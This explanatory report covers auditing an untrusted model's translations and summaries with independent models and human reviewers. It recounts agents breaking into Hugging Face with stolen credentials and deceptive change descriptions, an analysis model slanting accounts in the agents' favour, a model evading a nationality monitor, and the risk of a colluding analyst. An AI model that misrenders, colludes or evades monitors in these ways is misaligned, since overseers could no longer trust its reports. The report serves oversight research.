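# Checking an untrusted model's translations with independent models and human reviewers

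## What the check is and why it is needed

In AI oversight, translation auditing checks what an untrusted AI model reports about text that its human overseer cannot read. The overseer has other developers' models translate the same text, compares the translations, and asks people who can read the original to review some of them.

This report calls the untrusted model the suspect model. "Suspect" means only that nobody has yet established that the model's translations deserve trust. The source text is the original passage, which the overseer takes from records that the suspect model did not supply or edit. A rendering is any version of the source text in language the overseer can read, such as a translation from German or a spelled-out abbreviation. A checking translator is another model that translates the same source text without seeing the suspect model's rendering.

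### When an overseer needs a rendering

Foreign-language text is hard to check because there are rarely enough people who can read it. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of translated operator manuals for farm machinery, describes manufacturers who can get a manual into many languages within hours but don't have a competent reviewer for each one. Checking is the bottleneck for them, and it is likely to be one for anyone overseeing agents that work across languages.

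Agents' shorthand is harder to check because it has no native speakers. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cooperate on an invented emergency. One agent could see a sick alien's symptoms and treat it, while the other held the list of remedies, and every character they exchanged used up time. When the time limit was tight and the models could agree on conventions between rounds, the stronger ones moved from standard English to compact codes that people could not follow. They did this even though they had no monitor to evade and nothing to hide. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) gives a similar account of symbols that models evolve for efficient reasoning, in which symbols survive because they help the models reach correct answers, whether or not people can understand them.

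Then there is a model's own reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a working text that precedes the answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. That text can drift away from ordinary prose. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to a report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. (Graders of legibility can be strict about this: the scale in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts reasoning in a language other than the user's as illegible, even where an expert could translate it.)

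Davies and Bearman also distinguish readable reasoning from faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation behind the answer. A translation audit can establish that the English matches what the model wrote, but not that the original text is faithful. The audit also doesn't help when agents communicate without text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems whose agents pass internal numerical states to one another, which leaves nothing to translate.

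The untrusted model is often the most convenient translator for this material, and it may be the best one for shorthand, since it helped create the code. Investigators of a 2026 incident relied on a related model to read agents' records.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an agent leaves a note in a shared file: *Nach dem Test das Protokoll löschen, bevor der Prüfer es sieht.* (The note is invented for illustration.) A sound English version would be "After the test, delete the log before the auditor sees it." Here are some unsound ones:

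- "After the test, delete the minutes before the auditor sees them." *Protokoll* can mean a log, the minutes of a meeting or a protocol, and a translator without the surrounding lines could easily pick the wrong one.
- "After the test, tidy up the log ahead of the audit." Most of the original has some counterpart here, but the concealment has gone.
- "After the test, delete the log." This is true as far as it goes. It leaves out the auditor.

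An honest error is a mistake that leans in no particular direction. Slant is a repeated lean in one direction, such as softening harsh wording or omitting damaging details. It need not be planned. A deliberate misstatement is a wrong translation that the model produces because of what the overseer will then believe. All three are misrenderings when they change the meaning in a way that matters to the overseer.

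Each English sentence above could come from more than one fault. A model might well write "minutes" to protect the agent, or "tidy up" with no aim at all. One Bengali translation in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) turned "drugs" into "medicine" in a test question about selling drugs to children, so the question seemed to be about pharmacy rather than dealing. The change could be read as a cover-up, but a poor choice of word explains it just as well.

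Slant has ordinary causes too. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) starts from signs that GPT models tone down sensitive wording when paraphrasing, even when nobody has asked them to. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses the term "soft censorship" for selective omission in models' descriptions of political figures, as opposed to outright refusal. Readers who see a refusal at least know that something is missing. The human reviewers in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) found translations that were grammatical and close to the original in meaning but still carried strong cultural bias, so a general verdict of "accurate" does not rule out slant.

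Models also resolve ambiguities in a request without telling the user. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked models to translate recipes without specifying the target language, and included a charged term such as "aggressor" or "neighbour" in the prompt. The models chose a language themselves rather than simply declining or asking which one the user wanted, and the charged term affected their choice.

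### Why a fluent rendering gives no warning

A reader who knows only English can judge how well a translation reads in English but can't check it against the original. Changing a word or two can make the translation wrong while it reads just as well. In one test item from Oksanen's study of manuals, an electrical supply that "must not be connected" becomes one that "may be connected".

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how visitors to a language museum in Washington judged translations. Each visitor saw a short Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures the message described. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The translation suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes,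 but the correct picture showed a floor. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed errors of every kind. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed wrong meanings, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. Visitors with no Spanish often accepted a bad translation without believing it was right, because they had no method for judging it and no other information to use.

These were unintentional errors in a low-stakes game, so the study probably overstates how well readers would do against a model that mistranslates deliberately. Fluent writing would help such a model hide its mistranslations, because people respond to fluency. In an earlier pilot, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to awkward translations than to misleading ones.

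An AI judge that scores overall quality can also miss specific errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) compared AI judges' general quality scores with specific checks on what each translation had to get right. The judges gave scores equivalent to "good" to models whose translations often failed the checks.

### Why asking the suspect model again gives weak assurance

The easiest check is to ask the suspect model whether its translation was faithful. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses such follow-up questions as a baseline and describes them as a test of the model's honesty and self-knowledge, but the overseer already doubts the model's honesty. The paper also tries showing a model its own transcript as if it were someone else's, which could make it less likely to stick to its earlier answers. This is sensible, but a model that misreads *Protokoll* can misread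 it again in a fresh conversation.

Asking for explanations has a subtler problem. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a model that is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". The model generates this answer from an input that now includes the question, so the answer does not show that the model had chosen 7 beforehand. An account of why the model wrote "tidy up" has the same weakness, because the model composes it afterwards as new text.

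Asking the same model for a second translation, or for a grade on its first, mostly measures consistency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-written software, compares having a model check its own work to marking one's own homework. It cites evidence that models recognise their own writing and score it more generously than people do. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026) describes a translation system whose verifier runs on the same model family as the translator (models that share a developer and a line of training), and calls this the weakest link.

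Back-translation seems to be a stronger check, but it can also miss errors. A person writes in English, a machine translates the text into Spanish, a machine translates the Spanish back, and the person compares the two English texts. Oksanen cites a study with physicians in which back-translation exposed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. But the result depends on the quality of both translations, a limit that *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges even though its design sends the return translation as a separate request with no context. Early research used the idiom "tit for tat" to show that a bad outward translation can come back as perfect English.

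In his own experiment, Oksanen planted errors in translated manuals and fine-tuned a small model to translate them back into English. The tuned model scored higher for translation quality than its untuned version, but its translations no longer showed many of the errors that had been visible before tuning, especially cases where "must" had weakened to "should" or "may". Nobody had trained it to hide errors, but it had learned to reproduce the manufacturer's standard English, so it probably wrote the standard sentence where the altered one should have appeared.

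An overseer auditing a suspect model is in a worse position than the person in that example. The overseer starts with the German text, so the round trip ends in German, which the overseer cannot read. If the same model translates in both directions, it can render *löschen* ("delete") as "tidy up" in the English and still return *löschen* in the German, most easily when the original is still in its context.

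The comparison therefore has to come from another source. If that source is a model, it need not be more capable than the translator. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a test of factual knowledge, models of the same size from different families checked each other about as effectively as a much stronger model could. A stronger checker did help on open-ended recall of facts. Translation differs from both tasks, so the first result is only encouraging evidence that a model of similar size could check translations.

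### One passage through the audit

Suppose the suspect model translated the German note as "After the test, tidy up the log ahead of the audit."

The overseer first copies the source text (the note and the lines around it) from the system's own storage and keeps the copy where the suspect model cannot alter it. Oksanen recorded a revision and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for every manual, and the same practice works here. If the suspect model picks or retypes the passages, every later step can be done correctly and still rely on a doctored text.

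A checking translator then translates the note from the German and the surrounding lines. It isn't shown the suspect model's English, which might bias its wording towards "tidy up". It should come from a different model family, because related models may have similar blind spots. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute has raised this risk. Suppose the checking translator produces "After the test, delete the log before the auditor sees it."

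The overseer then compares the two translations, usually with software, and gives the pair a disagreement score for how far they differ in meaning. The difference between "ahead of the audit" and "before the auditor sees it" might be a matter of style, but "tidy up" and "delete" differ in meaning. The question put to the software matters. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, found that asking a model whether two outputs came from the same source held up better under attempts at manipulation than asking which output was better.

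If the score passes a threshold, the passage is flagged for further review. A flag does not show which translation is wrong, because the checking translator also makes mistakes. A passage without a flag may still be wrong, since both models may have misread the source in the same way, which is called a shared error.

A person who reads German then checks the original note and confirms that *löschen* means "delete" and that the clause about the auditor belongs there. Reviewers also read a sample of passages, including some that were not flagged. This spot check is the audit's main chance of finding errors that the models share.

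Some passages stay in dispute. The reviewer may not know what *Protokoll* refers to in this system, or the stakes may be too high to rely on one person's reading. The overseer then escalates the passage to a slower, more expensive and more trusted check, such as a second linguist or an engineer who can find out whether a log really disappeared after the test.

### A wrong rendering is not proof of intent

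After this check, the overseer can say with decent confidence that "tidy up the log" mistranslates the note. Determining whether the suspect model meant to mislead requires different evidence.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, which excludes mere mistakes. One of their examples closely resembles a slanted translation. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned this, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith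 and colleagues think the reflex is more likely but say that the summaries alone are not enough to tell.

Shkolnikov reduces the problem to two coin flips. One decides whether a system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to having done so. Sometimes the system trades and denies it. The denial looks like a lie, but the system did not select it for its effect on anyone.

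Several mistranslations that all favour the agent are more suspicious than one, though a bias from training would produce the same pattern. Asking another model to judge the motive from the wording is not much help, because *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models tend to fall back on factual accuracy as a stand-in for honesty. Experiments on the suspect model are more promising. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the model's situation and watching whether its behaviour follows what it believes about its audience. For the German note, a tester could submit the same sentence with no auditor in the scenario, or with instructions suggesting that nobody will rely on the English, and see whether the model then translates *löschen* as "delete".

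Even before those results are in, a confirmed mistranslation is reason enough for the overseer to stop relying on the suspect model for that kind of passage and to recheck the ones it has already translated.

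## An investigation that relied on a related model to read agent records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. To read the agents' records, they had to rely on a model they had reason to doubt, and they could recheck only a small part of its work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how they read the records and why this method limits what they can conclude.

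The researchers used their model to summarise and classify mostly English text, not to translate between languages. They still depended on it as they would on a translation model, because they based their view of the records on its account and had mostly not read the records themselves.

### Reading the records

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The agents had also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. The team had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the logs only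 there.

The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, for most of the reading. OpenAI supplied the API credits (prepaid use of the model) for free, and the team estimates it used roughly $400,000 worth.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and an internal OpenAI model made up nearly all the rest. In the largest batch of transcripts Sol read, 122 of 1,196, or about a tenth, came from other copies of itself. Outsiders can't tell how closely Sol is related to the internal model, because OpenAI redacted some details of the internal model's training.

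The researchers described a behaviour they wanted to find, such as an agent helping others with no clear benefit to its own task. Sol went through the transcripts piece by piece, listed the entries that seemed to match, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The team ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set. For each sweep, another Sol agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report. The researchers read from these reports and the excerpts in them. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps the team had no time to read much of it.

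An error early in this process is hard to recover from. If Sol passes over an entry during a sweep, nobody is likely to see it later, and if Sol explains an entry wrongly, the next agent may start from that explanation. The researchers also read some randomly chosen stretches of transcript and others that OpenAI staff pointed out, so Sol did not select everything they read.

The agents' private vocabulary made their records harder to interpret. Wijk told The Indian Express that code words such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned" often tripped up the AI analysis. Until their third visit, the researchers also mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They never worked out what one agent meant by "binding the forge".

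Readers of the published report are one step further from the source text. OpenAI allowed the authors to print only thirty verbatim excerpts of chain of thought, so they paraphrased others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because even a marked paraphrase would have seemed too precise. An overseer could have a translating model mark uncertain phrases in the same way, but the marks would help only if the model could detect its own uncertainty.

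### Errors that the team missed

Wijk and colleagues expect that their analysis still contains undetected errors, because they were slow to notice some of the errors they found. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the team did not realise for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also missed things when it searched. On the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the agents' activity these covered. They took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent traced three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six. A person can check a reported match by opening the transcript, but checking a report of no match requires another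 search, as does checking whether a translation has left out a clause.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) included his assessment in the lessons for companies that deploy AI agents.

The authors believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors, but they did not test this. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, which seems right given the reading speeds above. They can't give an error rate because they know only about the mistakes they happened to find, and the true number is presumably higher.

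### A lean towards the agents' side

Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. "It was very credulous," Wijk told The Indian Express. The authors worry that Sol's choice of anecdotes and its summaries were slanted, making the agents seem less deceptive than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated.

In the clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository and gave the change an innocuous, inaccurate description. The first analysis agent's write-up did not explicitly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and the authors call its account substantially misleading. A second analysis agent, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the submitting agent knew,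 the repository's owner might have approved it too.

The second opinion was further from the authors' reading than the first, and the truth lay outside the range between them. An overseer with only the two write-ups might have wrongly treated the second as a correction, or assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between. The disagreement was still a good reason to look at the original record. The authors did not see either agent straightforwardly lie, and they have no specific evidence that either intentionally understated the deception.

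It is also unclear how much of the leniency came from Sol's relation to the agents. Sol may have readily accepted their reasoning because OpenAI had trained it in similar ways. Or it may tend to accept any account it reads, in which case another company's model might well do the same. Wijk's word "credulous" fits the second explanation a little better. Someone would have to give the same transcripts to an unrelated model to distinguish the two explanations, and a model from another family would help only to the extent that its errors differ from Sol's. Changing the prompts helped somewhat.

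### No protection against a dishonest analyst

Wijk and colleagues state that their method would not have withstood deliberate deception by Sol. They had reason for concern because copies of Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity that Sol knew to be unwanted. They also thought that reading about such cooperation might make collusion more salient to the analyst. METR (2026) had evaluated Sol in June, but mainly for capabilities rather than alignment. The team noticed no specific case of Sol lying during the investigation, but they are not confident that they would have detected one.

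Some findings depend on Sol's honesty more than others. When Sol pointed to a damaging passage and a person then read it in context, the finding no longer depended on Sol's honesty. But the sweeps for attempts to deceive humans found only rare and weak examples. A dishonest analyst could have produced that result by leaving things out, so the authors attach a warning to it.

Greenblatt had no strong reason to believe that the analysis agents would sabotage the work this time, but he lists this among several mitigating factors that will probably not apply to future incidents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) discussed the same worry and repeated his half-joking name for the project, a "slop-vestigation". Some forum readers were harsher, arguing that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. They are right about the method, but their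 argument is not evidence that Sol was scheming.

### Two kinds of spot check

The researchers found it difficult to check Sol's work by hand. A message or a line of reasoning usually made little sense without much of the surrounding text, so they could not check Sol's description of it by reading that passage alone. Sol's reports were also long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The team deferred to Sol to a substantial extent. Greenblatt says that they did their best to check the most important claims manually and asked the analysis agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it mainly tests the claims that Sol included.

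A check on timestamps went much better. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent had started and finished, but not when it had taken each action. With a lot of help from analysis agents, the team built a program that looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a clock command. The program then estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. To test it, the team asked OpenAI for the true times of twenty actions, ten whose times the program had found and ten whose times it had estimated. The found times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

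This check was easy because each question had a single right answer, the answer came from a record that Sol had not produced, and nobody had to understand what the agent was doing. But twenty cases are too few to rule out rare failures. In a larger test, the team hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error over about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

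OpenAI could look up when an agent ran a command, but it had no record showing what the agent meant by "poisoned" or whether Sol had described an episode fairly. The best available check on those questions was a person who had read enough of the surrounding text to judge, and the investigation had too few such people.

Checking Sol's summaries also could not make up for transcripts the team did not have. OpenAI estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts from the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Greenblatt says the team's understanding of what had happened changed greatly once it received the fuller set.

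### Could another family's model have done the reading?

After publication, readers asked whether OpenAI had let the team use models from other families, such as Anthropic's Claude or open-weight models like DeepSeek and Kimi, which anyone can download and run. Wijk and colleagues do not settle this in their report. They say that OpenAI gave them credits for Sol and that they sorted messages by topic with GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. This shows that they could use a model other than Sol, but not whether they could use one from another family.

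OpenAI may well have objected to sending the transcripts to a competitor, since it kept the logs in its own offices and limited how much raw reasoning the authors could print. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, but setting it up would have taken some of the team's six days. Both points are guesses, because neither side explains the decision in the report.

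Hugging Face ran into another obstacle when it analyzed the attack. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services but were blocked, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face says it then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. The METR and Redwood team had run into similar filters on Sol until OpenAI switched them off. An overseer who plans to use another company's model as a check should therefore find out early whether it will process the material, since the passages it refuses may be the ones that most need a second reading.

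## Choosing checking translators and keeping them separate

An overseer wants a checking translator whose mistakes differ from the suspect model's. Picking a model from another company is a first step, but models from different companies can share training text, teacher models and tendencies. Nobody seems to have compared ways of choosing a translator for this purpose. The closest evidence comes from tests of model ancestry, mostly built to catch licence violations and copying, and from a study of how often models give the same wrong answers to exam-style questions.

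### Five ways two models can be related

Two models from the same developer may share flaws. Companies tend to reuse data and training methods from one model to the next, so a flaw in either can affect all of a company's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap substantially more between models with the same developer or the same base architecture. An outsider can usually find out which company released a model, but that company may have adapted another developer's model.

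Two translators adapted from one base model start with the same base weights, the numbers set in a model's first and longest round of training, so they start with the same knowledge of German. If the base model tended to translate *Protokoll* as "minutes", a little extra training for some other job would probably not change that. Outsiders can test for shared base weights with fair success.

Overlapping web text is harder to avoid because all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as one possible reason GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar forecasting errors. For translators, the worst source of shared errors may be pages that older translation software wrote. If the software got an idiom wrong on thousands of pages, two developers who collected those pages could independently teach their models the same error. Outsiders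 can rarely check for this overlap because developers seldom publish their training data.

One model may also have been trained on another's outputs, which is called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes how a "student" model picks up a "teacher" model's knowledge and capabilities this way. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. Methods for detecting distillation work well in some laboratory settings and badly in others.

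Finally, two models may have had similar later training, in which developers use human ratings and other feedback to make a model more helpful. If raters at two companies prefer polite wording, both companies' models may learn to soften harsh sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this convergence as another cause of shared errors but doesn't isolate its effect. Tests of ancestry aren't designed to find it, so an overseer has to look at how the models behave.

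### Testing for shared weights

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The tester only needs to be able to prompt the models. They send the same short random prompts to the model in question and its possible parents, and record the first token of each reply. The prompts avoid openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish the same way. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.

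Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the tester needs a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues computed the same score for control models that were not ancestors of the tested model. They named a parent only if its score was higher than every other model's by more than chance would explain, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. When they chose the prompts more cleverly, 500 gave similar accuracy. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that an overseer would want as translators.

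For an audit, the missed pairs matter most, because in each one the overseer would mistake a related model for an independent one. False alarms are less of a problem. Nikolić and colleagues got more of them as they added prompts, because the test began to flag models that behaved alike without common ancestry. Flagging such models is an error in a licence dispute, but an overseer should be wary of any checking translator that behaves unusually like the suspect model, whatever the reason.

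The choice of controls also affects accuracy. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct verdicts dropped to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. An overseer auditing German translations would therefore want several controls that handle German well. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to beat it. A developer who knew about it could add noise to a model's outputs to hide which model it was derived from.

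*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a different clue, the order of the original model's training examples. Models memorize recent examples better than early ones, so a derived model's behaviour should still reflect that order. The tester needs a record of the order, which outsiders have only if the developer shares it.

### Distillation between laboratories

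Researchers have used one model family's translations to train a model from another family. According to a Reuters review carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If GPT-4o mini regularly mistranslated a term, the Qwen model could have learned the mistake. Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026), reporting on the same review, says Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They corrected and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models on it, which may have removed some of the errors.

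Other cases are only alleged. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the requests it describes concerned reasoning, coding and tool use, not translation. But some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, and a model trained on those versions could pick up a slant.

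Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September, in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot. A later claim that both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rests largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical records to support it. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

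These disputes matter for choosing a translator. After the Hugging Face investigation, readers suggested using DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as outside readers of the OpenAI agents' transcripts. If the accusations are true, those models are less separate from OpenAI's than they appear, though they could still be useful. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distilled student models moved closer to their teachers in meaning but could still be partly told apart from them, so some of a student's errors may differ from its teacher's.

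Chinese models can also influence American ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. It also reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with a model, which leaves that model's developer with little to trace.

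An overseer can't repeat Anthropic's investigation, because it relied on network addresses and details of the requests that only the service provider holds. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, work from the models themselves. They take text by several possible teachers and measure how probable it is under the student and under an earlier version of the student. Their score for each text is

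score = *L*(earlier version) − *L*(student),

where *L* is higher when the text is less probable under that model. The teacher whose text gained the most probability between the two versions is the likeliest source. The earlier version is essential because some text is easy for any model to predict. Without it, raw probability never picked out the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

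When the true teacher was one of four candidates, this method identified it almost every time across 19 students the team had trained. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. The team also tested seven public models that others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and identified R1 among ten candidates every time.

An overseer usually has the harder task of deciding whether the checking translator learned from any of the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues needed a threshold for this, and the right threshold depended on the teacher. They were right 82.9% of the time for new students of familiar teachers and 60.5% of the time for new teachers, compared with 50% for guessing. Their stricter significance test detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, a teacher that doesn't write out long reasoning.

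To use the method, the tester must be able to read token probabilities from both the student and its earlier version, which is easiest with open-weight models. For the DeepSeek-R1 students, accuracy fell to zero when the authors used only the teacher's final answers without its reasoning, and many commercial models don't show their full reasoning. The authors also assumed that each student had at most one teacher.

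Some smaller studies report perfect scores. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group the tested model resembled. They caught every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but used only one teacher. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reached 100% in a small test by training a stand-in for each model on its text and comparing how the stand-ins processed text internally. The detector in *Watermark Basins* (2026) works only if the teacher's developer hid a statistical mark in the teacher's output, and further training on clean data weakens the signal.

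A negative result from any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that two translators are separate. Rawat and colleagues describe modern model lineages as already heavily entangled, and it is safer to assume that strong recent models share some ancestry than to try to rule it out.

### Predicting which models fail together

The overseer can also compare how the models write instead of tracing their ancestry. Tieman and Markou tested whether differences in models' ordinary text predict which models make the same mistakes on other tasks (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, September 2026).

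They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different the responses were with a file compressor. A compressor shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts follow similar patterns, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one of them alone. With *C* for compressed length and *xy* for the two texts joined together, the distance is

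distance(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Some of this distance only reflects which characters each model uses. To correct for this, the characters in every response were shuffled, the distances were measured again, and only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not predict was kept. Granite and Hermes had almost the same raw distance as GPT-5.6 and Grok, but after the correction the first pair was closer than its characters predicted and the second slightly further apart. Pairs with a larger raw distance failed together slightly more often, but pairs with a larger corrected distance failed together less often.

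To measure joint failure, the authors had each model answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times per question. For each two models, they paired every answer from one with every answer from the other and discarded the pairings where both were right. The rate of joint failure is the share of remaining pairings in which both models gave the *same* wrong answer. Some wrong answers attract nearly every model, so the authors estimated the agreement that chance would produce from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. The final measure is

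(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It is zero when two models share no more wrong answers than chance predicts.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently failed together less often. The average rank correlation between corrected distance and joint failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' ability and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but only four benchmarks could rule out zero on their own. Joint failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. There was almost no such trend for differences in meaning, which are the more obvious thing to measure.

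The correlation is modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. None of the benchmarks tested translation. Tieman and Markou also left out the few responses with more than 20 Chinese-type characters, to keep language differences from dominating the measure. They studied existing pairs of models and did not test whether choosing a distant pair improves a system. In an audit, the measure could help in choosing between two translators that look equally good, but it shouldn't be the only basis for the choice. It covers ordinary errors, not deliberate misstatements.

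### Keeping the translators apart

A checking translator from an unrelated model family is of little use if the suspect model can influence what the translator reads. The overseer can limit that influence in five steps. The case for each step is mostly reasoning about what could go wrong, since nobody seems to have measured a step's effect by running the audit without it.

1. Take the source text from logs that the suspect model cannot edit, and take all of it or let the overseer choose the sample. Otherwise every translator may be working from a doctored or selective text.

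2. Cut the text into passages by a fixed rule, such as one message at a time, and check that every line of the log falls into some passage. Boundaries can hide things. "Before the auditor sees it" looks harmless if it sits in a different passage from "delete the log", and a line that falls between two passages disappears. The suspect model should receive the same passages as the checking translator, so that each of its renderings has a counterpart.

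3. Give each translator the same surrounding lines, glossary and instructions. Otherwise one may write "log" and the other "minutes" only because one of them saw the previous message. The drawback is that identical context can cause identical errors. If the suspect model wrote the glossary, both translators may repeat its mistake and the comparison will show nothing. The context should therefore come from the logs or from people.

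4. Hide the suspect model's rendering and its identity from the checking translator. Hiding the rendering keeps the translator from copying its wording, and hiding the identity makes it harder for a model to favour a relative, or to cooperate with one. The overseer should start a new session for each request and give the translator no access to shared files, where the suspect model's version might be lying around. Names in the source text may give the author away, and replacing them with neutral labels helps if every translator gets the same labels. The source text may even contain instructions to whoever translates it, so the prompt should tell the translator to render such instructions and not follow them.

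5. Use a comparer from outside the suspect model's family. Models that judge other models' work can favour those similar to themselves, so a related comparer might dismiss "tidy up" against "delete" as a matter of style. A comparer related to the checking translator has the opposite problem, because it may side with the checker and flag too much. That wastes reviewers' time, but it is less dangerous than a missed misrendering. A third family is better than either, and it should see the two renderings without labels and in random order.

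These steps don't make the models' knowledge any more separate, so shared errors can still get through.

### A distant model that reads badly or a close one that reads well

For common languages, the overseer may have several models from different families that read the language well. For a rare language or an unusual dialect, the only model that reads it well may be closely related to the untrusted model.

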